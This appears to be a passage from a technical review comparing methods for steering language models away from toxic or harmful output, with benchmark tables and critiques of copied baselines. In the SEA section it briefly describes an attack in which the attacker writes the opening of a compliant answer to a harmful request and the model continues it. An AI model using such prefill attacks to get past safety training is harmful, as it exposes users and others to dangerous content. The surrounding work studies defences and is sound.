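| Toxicity probability without and with PPLM | 0.48 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.520 and 0.518 |

Unequal numbers of draws certainly exaggerated PPLM's effect in Gehman and colleagues' study, but they cannot explain the whole conflict. Even at the upper limit of 0.37, PPLM would have lowered toxicity probability by 11 points. Krause and colleagues also found a clear effect with equal draws, and more draws would not have hidden it. If all their non-toxic prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, toxicity probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15 over 10 draws would become 0.51 and 0.33 over 25.

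GPT-2 Large lies between the two versions on which PPLM worked, so size alone is unlikely to explain the different results. Sampling from ten tokens may have helped PPLM in the 2020 study, but it cannot explain why PPLM worked for Krause and colleagues, who used nucleus sampling, as Liu and colleagues did.

On RealToxicityPrompts, PPLM reduced toxicity probability more on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones, even though non-toxic prompts leave less toxicity to remove. The reductions were 65% on non-toxic prompts and 44% on toxic ones in the 2020 study, and 40% and 4% in Krause and colleagues' study. Dathathri and colleagues, by contrast, found a large drop only on adversarial triggers.

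With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on PPLM's 0.518 is about three percentage points. Random variation could therefore hide a small benefit, but not one of ten points or more.

**Changes in Perspective.** Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts from the DExperts study with a newer version of Perspective. All the scores fell, but most methods kept almost the same relative position. The exception among the methods that Liu and colleagues had tested was DAPT, whose text now scored as relatively less toxic. The old version of the scorer therefore does not explain PPLM's poor result.

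Liu and colleagues chose PPLM's step size and number of updates using only twenty non-toxic prompts. With so few prompts, a toxicity probability near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so they could easily have missed the best settings. But they chose ten updates with a step size of 0.20, the same values that worked for Krause and colleagues on GPT-2 XL. Settings that work for one model may not work for another, and no study has tried a range of step sizes on GPT-2 Large with enough prompts to tell.

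The remaining possible explanation is a problem in how Liu and colleagues applied PPLM to GPT-2 Large. They had to retrain its toxicity classifier because the original fits only GPT-2 Medium, and a poor classifier would steer the text in an unhelpful direction. Some evidence supports this explanation. Perplexity rose from 25 to 33, so PPLM did change the text. PPLM was also weak in their sentiment test, where steering towards positive text raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to only 53%. In Krause and colleagues' sentiment test, however, people rated PPLM's text clearly more positive than GPT-2 XL's (3.47 against 2.89 out of 5).

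The idea that the classifier is faulty is still conjecture, and the perplexity figure is ambiguous. In the sentiment test, Liu and colleagues traced PPLM's high average perplexity to occasional texts with extreme values. If the same happened in the toxicity test, PPLM may have left most texts almost unchanged and ruined a few.

Weighted decoding removes more toxicity either way, and the conflict affects only how much more. Even if PPLM works as well as Krause and colleagues found, GeDi removed about twice as much toxicity on non-toxic prompts. Both studies come from the inventors of the winning method, whereas Gehman and colleagues were mainly presenting a dataset. But their study compared PPLM only with methods that ignore context.

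### TRACE: forecasting with a simpler model

Reported toxicity is much lower for newer versions of weighted decoding, which better forecast how the text will continue. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) make this forecast with a simpler imitation of the base model instead of the base model itself. The imitation is a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a fixed number of states, here 4,096. At each step it moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. These states are numbered categories, unrelated to GPT-2's hidden states. Weng and colleagues trained the imitation on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Large.

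The attribute model is even simpler. It gives each token v a fixed weight w(v) between 0 and 1, and the estimated probability that a text is non-toxic is the product of its tokens' weights. With both parts this simple, a program can average over every possible continuation without generating any. Let F_k(z) be the expected product of the weights of the next k tokens, starting from state z. Then F₀(z) = 1, and

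F_k(z) = Σ P(z′|z) · W(z′) · F_{k−1}(z′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states z′ and W(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that state z′ emits. The program works backwards from the end of the text and stores the results, which it can reuse for every prompt.

Suppose there are only two states, "calm" and "hostile", with average weights of 0.99 and 0.80. A calm text stays calm with probability 0.9 at each step, and a hostile text stays hostile with probability 0.7. With one token left to write, F₁(calm) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.97, and F₁(hostile) = 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.86. With two tokens left, the values are 0.93 and 0.77.

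To score a candidate token, TRACE averages these values over the states the text could be in after that token, then multiplies the average by the token's weight. If "left" leads to the calm state with probability 0.9 and has a weight of 1, its score is 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.91. If "hit" leads to the calm state with probability 0.2 and has a weight of 0.9, its score is 0.72. TRACE then multiplies the base model's probabilities by these scores, as FUDGE does.

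Like vocabulary shift, the token weights ignore word order. Weng and colleagues found that the weights fit Perspective's scores much worse than a neural classifier did, with an error (cross-entropy) of 0.386 against 0.007. The forecast makes up for some of this. For example, "her" can have a harmless weight and still get a low score after "he grabbed" if it leads to states that often emit toxic words.

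TRACE lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026 on the same kind of test as in the DExperts study, with 10,000 non-toxic prompts and 25 draws per prompt. An extra step that pushes the forecasts towards 0 or 1 lowered it to 0.016, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8. Weng and colleagues also tested DPO (direct preference optimisation), which retrains the base model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. DPO also reached 0.026, but its text was less varied, with a distinct-2 of 0.76 against 0.87 for TRACE without the extra step.

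TRACE's training gave it an advantage over DExperts. Weng and colleagues trained its token weights on Perspective's scores for GPT-2 Large's continuations of other prompts from the dataset, so training used the same scorer, base model and kind of prompt as the test. DExperts was trained on online comments labeled by people.

### LTLA: giving the forecast more context

A hidden Markov model loses most information about earlier text because it can keep only what fits in its current state. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". GPT-2 would predict "season" or "game" next, but the hidden Markov model's predictions barely change when "employee" replaces "coach".

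Their method, LTLA ("learning to look ahead"), uses a single trained layer to convert GPT-2's hidden state into a probability for each of the hidden Markov model's 4,096 states. It does this once per step, then uses the hidden Markov model to update the probabilities for each candidate token, so GPT-2 doesn't have to process each candidate separately. Like SASA, LTLA reads GPT-2's hidden states without changing them, so it is still weighted decoding.

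LTLA lowered toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015. The main text mislabels this figure as both "average toxicity" and "maximum toxicity", but the appendix labels it correctly. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.152, compared with 0.163 for TRACE. LTLA's better forecast brought only a small gain over TRACE, perhaps because TRACE had left so little toxicity to remove.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested continuations of 1,000 tokens, and the equivalent figure fell from 0.226 to 0.006. If Perspective processed only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues report, it did not score most of each text.

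### The danger of copied baselines

TRACE's results table gives toxicity probabilities of 0.254 for GPT-2 and 0.518 for PPLM, which seems to show that PPLM doubles GPT-2's toxicity. PPLM's toxicity probability, expected maximum toxicity (0.520) and perplexity (32.58) are all identical to the 2021 figures. Weng and colleagues state in an appendix that they took the results for PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts from Liu and colleagues.

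| Method | Toxicity probability in the 2021 study | Toxicity probability in the TRACE table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.128 |

Only the GPT-2 figure changed between the two studies. Both used the same model and sampling settings, and the perplexity of GPT-2's text matched to within 0.5%. The most likely reason for the lower toxicity is that Perspective had started giving the same text lower scores. GeDi cut toxicity probability by more than half compared with the GPT-2 figure from its own study, although the last column makes GeDi look nearly useless and PPLM and DAPT look harmful.

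TRACE with the extra step cut toxicity probability by 94%, against 75% for DExperts. Comparing percentage cuts is fairer than comparing raw scores, but the cuts can still depend on the scorer. A more lenient scorer moves borderline texts below the 0.5 cutoff, and the methods may differ in how many such texts they produce. TRACE may well be better than DExperts, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

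Yidou-Weng and colleagues repeated the same rows in 2026, including the one for PPLM. Their TRACE row also matches the earlier paper exactly, so even the comparison between 0.016 and 0.015 seems to use a copied figure. Both tables take FUDGE's results from a paper on MuCoLa, another gradient-based method. FUDGE has a lower expected maximum toxicity than DExperts (0.302 against 0.314) but almost three times the toxicity probability (0.371 against 0.128). This strange combination may also reflect different scoring.

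The problem also affects human labels. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) compares a method that needs no toxicity classifier with PPLM, using the PPLM counts that Dathathri and colleagues had published. On the three ordinary prompts, the new method produced 6 toxic texts in 150 and PPLM produced 10. The difference could be due to chance or to annotators judging toxicity differently.

Rescoring the old texts would have avoided most of this. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts two years before TRACE appeared.

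## Do the results hold for newer models and chat answers?

Saglam and Kalogerias avoided the problem of copied baselines by rerunning every method they compared with TIDE, their gradient-based method for adjusting the prompt's embeddings, and rescoring all the text with Perspective. They tested GPT-2 Large and three open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B). All four are pretrained models without safety training. On the newer models, the main alternative to TIDE was RAD, the weighted decoding method that adds a reward model's scores to the logits.

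### TIDE and RAD on four models

The main test used the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The table gives toxicity probability, with perplexity in brackets. Each row uses a different reference model for perplexity, so perplexities can be compared only within a row.

| Base model | No control | RAD, strength 50 | RAD, strength 100 | TIDE |
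|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 (4.1) | 0.120 (5.5) | 0.046 (7.2) | 0.003 (5.5) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617 (3.5) | 0.141 (4.5) | 0.069 (6.1) | 0.060 (5.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.295 (4.3) | 0.088 (5.2) | 0.054 (7.1) | 0.003 (4.2) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588 (3.4) | 0.121 (4.3) | 0.069 (6.0) | 0.002 (4.6) |

RAD works on the newer models almost as well as on GPT-2. At strength 100 it cut toxicity probability by 93% on GPT-2 and by 82% to 89% on the other three.

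TIDE did better still. On GPT-2, it matched the perplexity of RAD at strength 50 but left about 4 prompts with a toxic continuation, compared with 144 for RAD. Its lead was much smaller on Llama, the largest of the four models. TIDE's toxicity probability there was 0.060, compared with 0.098 for RAD at strength 75, which had the same perplexity. But RAD's average toxicity score over all continuations on Llama was slightly lower than TIDE's (0.150 compared with 0.164).

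The ranking of two older weighted decoding methods, GeDi and DExperts, reversed. On GPT-2, GeDi lowered toxicity probability to 0.250 and DExperts only to 0.562, whereas DExperts had clearly beaten GeDi in Liu and colleagues' study. That study used non-toxic prompts and ordinary sampling, so either the harder prompts or the low temperature could explain the reversal.

Saglam and Kalogerias also used AttaQ, a set of 1,402 questions meant to draw out harmful answers. On these questions, Llama's toxicity probability was 0.101 without control, 0.030 with RAD at strength 50 and 0.001 with TIDE. Perspective scores only toxicity, so these low figures are weak evidence that the answers were harmless.

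### TIDE's scorer is also its judge

TIDE stops once a continuation's Perspective score falls below 0.5, which is also the cutoff used to calculate toxicity probability. A toxicity probability near zero therefore largely shows that the stopping rule works. RAD has no access to Perspective while generating text.

The stopping rule also affects the scores. On GPT-2, RAD at strength 100 had a lower expected maximum toxicity than TIDE (0.134 against 0.156), even though its toxicity probability was 15 times as high. TIDE brings nearly every text below the threshold and then stops, while RAD lowers scores generally but leaves some of the most toxic texts above the threshold.

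Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the same continuations with Detoxify to check whether TIDE's advantage depends on Perspective. They compared TIDE with the version of RAD closest to it in perplexity. The table gives expected maximum toxicity.

| Base model | RAD's strength | Perspective: TIDE | Perspective: RAD | Detoxify: TIDE | Detoxify: RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
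| Llama 3.1-8B | 75 | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 50 | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |

TIDE still comes out ahead on every model when Detoxify replaces Perspective as the scorer. Its advantage on GPT-2 shrinks from 25% to 6%, and its advantage on Llama is small under both scorers. The lead on Gemma and Qwen survives, so TIDE's gains there don't come only from quirks of Perspective. However, Detoxify inherits its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, so the two scorers aren't fully independent. The Detoxify check also covers only the maximum scores, not the near-zero toxicity probabilities that make TIDE look so strong.

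TIDE also had far more attempts. On GPT-2 it averaged 3.17 rounds of nine continuations each, so it used about 29 Perspective scores to choose its embeddings. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included a baseline with the same number of attempts, such as sampling from RAD repeatedly and discarding any text that scored 0.5 or more. Discarding might not help much at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated samples barely differ, but it would at higher temperatures.

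### The effect of temperature

SASA, which weights tokens using the base model's own hidden states, had almost no effect in the main test. At strength 100, it lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.639 to 0.621. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature, which gives the most likely token nearly all the probability and leaves SASA's adjustments too small to change that.

Suppose, for example, that the base model prefers an insult to a harmless word by 1 logit, or 2.7 to 1. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 widens the gap to 10 logits, or 22,000 to 1. SASA's scaled margins add up to one over all the candidates, so the harmless word might get 0.06 and the insult 0.04. At strength 100, the harmless word gains 2 logits on the insult, which overcomes a gap of 1 but not a gap of 10. RAD's rewards don't have to add up to one. If the harmless word's reward is 0.9 and the insult's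 is 0.4, the harmless word gains 50 logits at the same strength and becomes more likely than the insult at either temperature. The example assumes that the program applies the temperature before it adds the adjustment. In the opposite order, a low temperature would magnify the adjustment along with the gap.

If this explanation is right, a large enough strength should eventually reduce toxicity. It did on Gemma, where SASA at strength 500 cut toxicity probability from 0.588 to 0.252 but raised perplexity from 3.4 to 11.8.

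Saglam and Kalogerias repeated the test on two models at a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, temperature 0.1 | GPT-2 Large, temperature 1 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.1 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.639 | 0.991 | 0.295 | 0.637 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.046 | 0.226 | 0.054 | 0.492 |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.621 | 0.443 | 0.289 | 0.595 |
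| TIDE | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Taking more draws raises toxicity probability on its own, so the fair comparison is with the uncontrolled model at the same temperature. SASA's reduction grew from 3% to 55% on GPT-2, as the explanation predicts. On Qwen it grew only from 2% to 7%, so something besides temperature must be limiting SASA there. RAD was also less effective on Qwen at a temperature of 1, with a reduction of 23% against 77% on GPT-2. The low-temperature results alone would have suggested that RAD works well on both models.

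TIDE's two zeros are surprising. At a temperature of 1, the program stops once eight continuations have an average score below 0.5, even if some of them score well above 0.5. Yet none of the roughly 30,000 final continuations from GPT-2 counted as toxic. If they were newly sampled from the final embeddings, a few would probably have been toxic. If they were the texts that had already passed the check, zero would be expected.

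In that case, the relevant baseline for TIDE would be sampling from the base model until a continuation scores below 0.5. TIDE used about 160 scored continuations per run on GPT-2. Even if only one in twenty of the base model's continuations met that threshold, the chance of 160 failures in a row would be about 0.03%.

### SASA in its own tests

Ko and colleagues tested SASA with nucleus sampling and 25 continuations per prompt. On the hardest prompts, SASA at strength 500 lowered the toxicity probability of Llama-2-7B from 0.974 to 0.447, and RAD at the same strength lowered it to 0.499. The two had almost the same perplexity. The gap was wider on AttaQ, where the toxicity probability was 0.018 with SASA and 0.085 with RAD.

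SASA's advantage doesn't extend to easier, non-toxic prompts, where RAD had the better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. With GPT-2 Large, at a perplexity of about 10, the toxicity probability was 0.012 for RAD and 0.036 for SASA. SASA at strength 500 had the lowest toxicity probability, 0.008, but its perplexity was higher than RAD's. With Llama-2-7B, SASA at strength 100 and RAD at strength 500 had nearly equal expected maximum toxicity (0.146 and 0.143), but RAD's perplexity was lower, at 6.4 against 7.3.

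Ko and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions and behave safely. Without control, its toxicity probability on the hardest prompts was still 0.892, so such training evidently does not stop a model from continuing abusive text in the same tone. SASA lowered the probability by 81%, to 0.171, compared with a 54% reduction on Llama-2-7B. At a perplexity of about 7.4, expected maximum toxicity was 0.283 with SASA and 0.408 with RAD.

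Ko and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of an aligned model separate toxic from non-toxic text more clearly. This is plausible, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also newer than Llama-2-7B. Testing SASA on the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B would distinguish between the two explanations.

These tests provide no evidence about gradient-based steering on newer models, because PPLM appears only in the GPT-2 comparison. Ko and colleagues copied its scores from Deng and Raffel's paper. PPLM's toxicity probability of 0.240 is higher than the 0.191 for uncontrolled GPT-2. Copied figures produced the same pattern in the TRACE comparison.

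### Harmful answers: SEA against ARGS

Chat models pose a different problem because even a polite answer to a user's request can have dangerous content. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared a gradient-based method with weighted decoding on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset.

Their method, SEA ("simple energy adaptation"), first has the base model draft a complete answer. It then treats the logits at every position in the draft as adjustable numbers, y, and repeats the update

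y ← y + η · ∇(log p(y) + α · r(y)) + noise

Here p is the base model's probability of the answer, r is the score from a reward model, and η is the step size. The first term keeps the answer fluent and the second makes it safer. After up to 50 updates, the program converts the logits into words. Unlike PPLM, SEA adjusts the whole answer at once and adds random noise. However, it takes too few steps to guarantee that its samples follow the target distribution.

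The weighted decoding method was ARGS, which adds reward scores to the logits one token at a time. Yuan and colleagues also included best-of-64, which samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table gives the share of answers labeled harmful by a classifier that none of the methods used for control.

| Base model | No control | Best-of-64 | ARGS | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
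| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.0% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.4% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

SEA removed far more harmful answers than ARGS from the first three models, which had only supervised fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned model gave only four harmful answers in 520 without control, and one with either method.

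About three quarters of SEA's improvement on the 1B model came from parts of the procedure other than the reward gradient. When Yuan and colleagues switched off the reward term, the harmful share still fell from 66.0% to 19.6%, which is lower than ARGS achieved with the reward model. They attribute this to the random noise, which lets the program explore more answers than sampling alone. The noise could also have lowered the harmful share by garbling answers, since this measure doesn't distinguish a careful refusal from a garbled reply.

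ARGS also seems to have been a weak baseline. Although it chooses tokens to raise the reward, its answers to the harmful requests on the instruction-tuned model had a lower average reward than uncontrolled answers (−4.96 against −2.36). On school mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy from 32% to 20%. This may be because ARGS relies on the unreliable prefix scores that Rashid and colleagues analysed, whereas SEA scores only complete answers. A weighted decoding method with a scorer trained on prefixes, such as FUDGE, would have been a better test.

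Yuan and colleagues argue that SEA should also resist a common attack in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and has the model continue. SEA can revise all positions together, so a bad opening has less influence on what follows. In a test with 50 requests, no attack succeeded against SEA on the instruction-tuned model, while best-of-N sampling did worse as the planted opening grew longer. The test did not include ARGS, so it is unknown how well weighted decoding would resist the attack. It can't remove the opening either, but it can still favour tokens that turn the answer towards a refusal.

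### RE-Control and the quality of the value function

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a value function to steer the model's last hidden state. They report that this method, RE-Control, outperforms existing techniques that leave the model unchanged, among which they count prompting and guided decoding. This agrees with the SEA result, where following a gradient also beat choosing tokens by reward.

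Such a win means less if the rival's scorer works poorly. The weighted decoding method of Mudgal and colleagues also relies on a value function. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that this method failed to improve Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Changing the learning rate and the value function's design did not help, even when the design was the one Kong and colleagues had used. The same approach had worked when another model, Qwen-3-8B, wrote the training answers. ARGS avoided the problem because it scores tokens directly with the reward model instead of a value function.

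RE-Control could fail in the same way. To separate the effect of the method from that of the scorer, one could train a single value function and use it to weight candidate tokens in one run and to supply gradients in another. Any difference in the answers would then come from how each method used the scores.

A high reward on HH-RLHF is also an imperfect sign of safety. People chose the better answer in each pair partly for helpfulness, so a method can raise the average reward by answering harmless questions more fully, without refusing any more of the dangerous ones.

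Later work has mostly compared RE-Control with methods derived from it. *Pref-CTRL* reports consistently better results than RE-Control and about the same results as the retraining method DPO. It tests only single questions, not conversations, and cautions that the best step size and number of steps may differ between domains. The same difficulty may have caused PPLM to fail on GPT-2 Large.

*DNAlign* (2026) also uses 100 steps of gradient ascent on a value function, and is designed to limit the effect on ordinary answers. It records the hidden states of neutral prompts, then removes the part of the hidden-state shift that lies along the directions in which those states vary. If neutral states varied only along the first of two dimensions, a shift of (0.3, 0.4) would become (0, 0.4). The remaining shift could still alter answers to harmful requests while disturbing neutral text less.

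### BarrierSteer against other steering methods

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer, which corrects only the hidden states that score as unsafe, on four model families with ten kinds of hostile prompt. They report that it substantially lowered the share of attacks that succeeded and preserved accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests. It also avoided the excessive refusals they saw when steering with fixed vectors.

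The closest competitor was SaP, which also moves unsafe hidden states to the safe side of a boundary, but its boundaries are flat and it finds each correction by gradient descent rather than a direct formula. The result therefore supports one way of steering hidden states over another. It doesn't show whether weighted decoding would have stopped the same attacks.

BarrierSteer can also enforce several safety rules at once, which matters more for chat answers than for toxic continuations. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the scores for separate rules, such as avoiding violence and protecting privacy, the program combines them as

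B = −(1/κ) · ln(Σ exp(−κ · bₖ))

where κ controls how sharply the formula picks out the lowest score. With κ = 10 and scores of 0.5 and −0.2, B is −0.20, so the broken rule decides the outcome and the other rule cannot compensate for it. Adding up the two scores would have given 0.3 and let the violation pass. Weighted decoding that simply adds the biases for several rules has this weakness, though nothing prevents it from using the same formula.

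### A test of toxicity in both directions

In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), An, Park and colleagues tested SWAI, a new form of weighted decoding, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in labelled texts and gives it a fixed score for each class. At each step of generation, it takes the 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores for the target class, which multiplies their weights by about 4.5. As with vocabulary shift, the scores don't depend on context. The tokens most typical of non-toxic text include "government", "million" and "according", so steering towards that class partly steers the output towards the language of news reports.

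An and colleagues compared SWAI with GeDi, DExperts and plain prompting. They mention PPLM but did not test it or any other gradient-based method. In their toxicity test, they asked for toxic text in some cases and non-toxic text in others, and GPT-4o judged whether the output matched the request, so the scores do not measure suppression. Prompting scored only 50% for accuracy because the model almost never wrote toxic text when asked to, which is hardly a failure in a safety application.

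SWAI's accuracy was 78.3% and DExperts' was 76.9%, but the sample sizes seem to have been very different. The published percentages fit exactly if An and colleagues judged 300 texts from SWAI and 39 from DExperts, although multiples of these numbers would also fit. With 39 texts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If the counts are inferred in the same way, SWAI produced one toxic text in 196 attempts at non-toxic ones, and prompting with a simple instruction produced none in 200. The test therefore gives no reason to think that SWAI suppresses toxicity better than prompting does.

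### Missing comparisons

None of these tests on newer models includes PPLM, the gradient-based method in all the early comparisons. They instead compare TIDE with RAD and SASA, but not with TRACE or LTLA, which have the largest reported reductions in unsafe text for weighted decoding on GPT-2. They also compare SEA with ARGS, but not with a weighted decoding method that predicts how an answer will end. No study here tests both kinds of method in a conversation of several turns, where a harmful request can emerge gradually.

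The most useful missing test would compare BarrierSteer with weighted decoding on the same hostile prompts. BarrierSteer and FUDGE label their training texts the same way, so one set of labelled answers could train both. Researchers could then compare changing hidden states with changing token probabilities without giving either method better training data.

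## What happens to fluency and diversity as control gets stronger?

Stronger control usually removes more unsafe text, but it also makes the remaining text worse. In weighted decoding, large weights can concentrate probability on a few approved tokens, which makes the text repetitive, or favor tokens that do not fit the sentence, which makes it incoherent. Gradient-based steering can push hidden states to values that never occurred during the base model's training. Most samples may stay readable while a few become unreadable. In both methods, much of the damage comes from applying control at points in the text where it is not needed.

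### Repetition and incoherence in weighted decoding

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, damaged both fluency and diversity by varying a single weight, w. They controlled how rare a chatbot's words were by adding w · r(v) to the log-probability of each word v, where r(v) runs from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest. A positive w favours rare words, and a negative w favours common ones. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version and rated it, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

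| Weight | Repeated word pairs within a reply | Fluency | Making sense | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.6% | 3.19 | 3.28 | 2.41 |
| −4 | 2.0% | 3.37 | 3.52 | 2.76 |
| 0 | 0.2% | 3.53 | 3.58 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.45 | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 3.34 | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2.54 | 2.87 | 2.39 |

At a weight of −10, the chatbot favoured so few words that it repeated itself, even though every version in the table blocked repeated content words. Large positive weights made it incoherent. When a user mentioned studying law, the chatbot answered "Oh" at −5 and asked a sensible question at 3. At 7 it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced a jumble of words from several languages.

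Fluency fell slowly up to a weight of 6 and then dropped sharply at 8. Exponential weights can produce such a cliff. Suppose rare words together hold 0.1% of the probability, with r = 1 for all of them and r = 0 for every other word. A weight of 4 raises their share to 5%, a weight of 6 to 29%, and a weight of 8 to 75%. (The chatbot searched for the highest-scoring reply instead of sampling, but the rare words' advantage grows in the same way.)

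See and colleagues also point out that the sharp drop in fluency comes at different weights for different inputs. The standard deviation of the fluency ratings rose from 0.55 at a weight of 4 to 1.25 at a weight of 8, which suggests that some conversations were still fluent when others were not.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, found a similar sudden drop in fluency in GPT-2 and called it "attribute collapse". They trace it to the gap in scores between words that express the attribute and the ordinary words that hold a sentence together. In their example of steering the prompt "The painting" towards positive text, a GeDi-style comparison of two class-conditional models gives "good" a score of 0.91 and "of" a score of 0.38. At a control strength of 1, this favours "good" by a factor of 2.4. At a strength of 10, the factor is about 7,000, so "good" would be the more likely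 choice even if the base model gave "of" a thousand times its probability.

One check compared three lists of 200 tokens at each step: those the base model ranked highest, those the attribute scores ranked highest, and those that were likeliest after weighting. At high control strength, only about 1% of the tokens on the last list were also on both of the others. The program mostly chose words that suited the attribute but that the base model ranked low as continuations.

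The remedy from Zhong and colleagues replaces each class-conditional probability p with −1/ln p before computing the score, which narrows the gap to 0.67 against 0.46. Perplexity then stayed stable as strength increased, and the share of tokens on all three lists rose to about 10%. But the narrower gap can't be the whole explanation, because they used strengths of up to 140, at which even a ratio of 0.67 to 0.46 becomes a factor of more than 10^22. They acknowledge that they have not established why the remedy works.

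DExperts lost fluency more gradually. Liu and colleagues varied its strength from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts, where negative values steered towards negative sentiment, and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment control and perplexity. They chose ±3.2 because beyond that point control improved less for the same loss of fluency. The trade-off for toxicity was also smooth. DExperts samples only from tokens the base model already rates as likely, which may be why fluency never dropped suddenly, although a sudden drop could still occur beyond 3.4.

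### Hard constraints and variety

A hard constraint is the limiting case of weighted decoding, in which any token that would break a rule gets a weight of zero. Mahesh (*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested one as a remedy for gender stereotypes. Sentences about 20 occupations had to include at least one of ten words for assertiveness, such as "confident", and at least one of ten words for warmth, such as "caring". A program called Ctrl-G enforced the rule on GPT-2 Large by tracking which of the two requirements each sentence had met.

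All 10,000 sentences complied, but they used only 13 of the 100 possible word pairs. The choice of assertive word was especially narrow, with an entropy (a measure of how evenly the choices are spread) of 0.48 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.4 words. A Llama model fine-tuned on 750 example sentences complied 99.87% of the time and used all 100 pairs.

The constraint was only part of the cause. Ctrl-G used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence and so repeats the same clichés, whereas the fine-tuned model sampled at a temperature of 1. The fine-tuned model had also learned from sentences that combined the words in many ways. A safety filter should narrow the text much less than this constraint, which required certain words, because banning a few hundred words leaves tens of thousands available.

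Mahesh also ran Ctrl-G with a looser rule that accepted either kind of word, which makes the effect on fluency easier to isolate. With the same base model and beam search, requiring both kinds instead of either raised perplexity from 20.3 to 29.5.

### Rare collapses in gradient-based steering

*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers an explanation of how changing hidden states damages text. It assumes that the hidden states of ordinary text lie on or near a surface within the much larger space of possible states, and that the remaining layers work reliably only near that surface. Under this assumption, a small step changes the steered property while staying near the surface, but a larger step moves the state away from it and makes the later layers' output unreliable. PPLM's two anchors to the base model reduce this risk but do not remove it.

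Steering with vectors fixed in advance causes similar damage. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fluency declined sharply as two such methods became stronger. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction in its prompt reduced fluency only slightly, so the damage depends on what a method changes as well as how strongly it is applied.

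The clearest evidence on PPLM comes from a sentiment test by Liu and colleagues. They steered GPT-2 Large towards positive text and then towards negative text, starting from neutral prompts and from prompts with the opposite sentiment. The table gives the share of positive continuations for neutral prompts only. Without control, that share was 50%.

| Method | Steered positive: share positive | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Steered negative: share positive | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
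|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 94% | 46 | 0.83 | 4% | 46 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 86% | 58 | 0.80 | 9% | 84 | 0.84 |
| PPLM | 53% | 142 | 0.86 | 39% | 182 | 0.87 |

Uncontrolled GPT-2 had a perplexity of 29 and a distinct-2 of 0.84. PPLM had by far the highest perplexity and the least control. Liu and colleagues attribute its high perplexity to occasional extreme texts, a few of which are enough to raise the mean sharply. If 99 texts out of 100 had a perplexity of 30, a single text at 11,230 would raise the mean to 142.

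These collapses were probably gibberish rather than the loops of one repeated word that PPLM can also produce. A long loop tends to have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. It would also have lowered distinct-2.

PPLM's fixed step size may be part of the reason. It pushes a text that already has the wanted sentiment as far as one that doesn't, and some of those pushes may end in a region where the base model no longer works properly. Once the model produces a nonsensical token, it conditions all later tokens on it.

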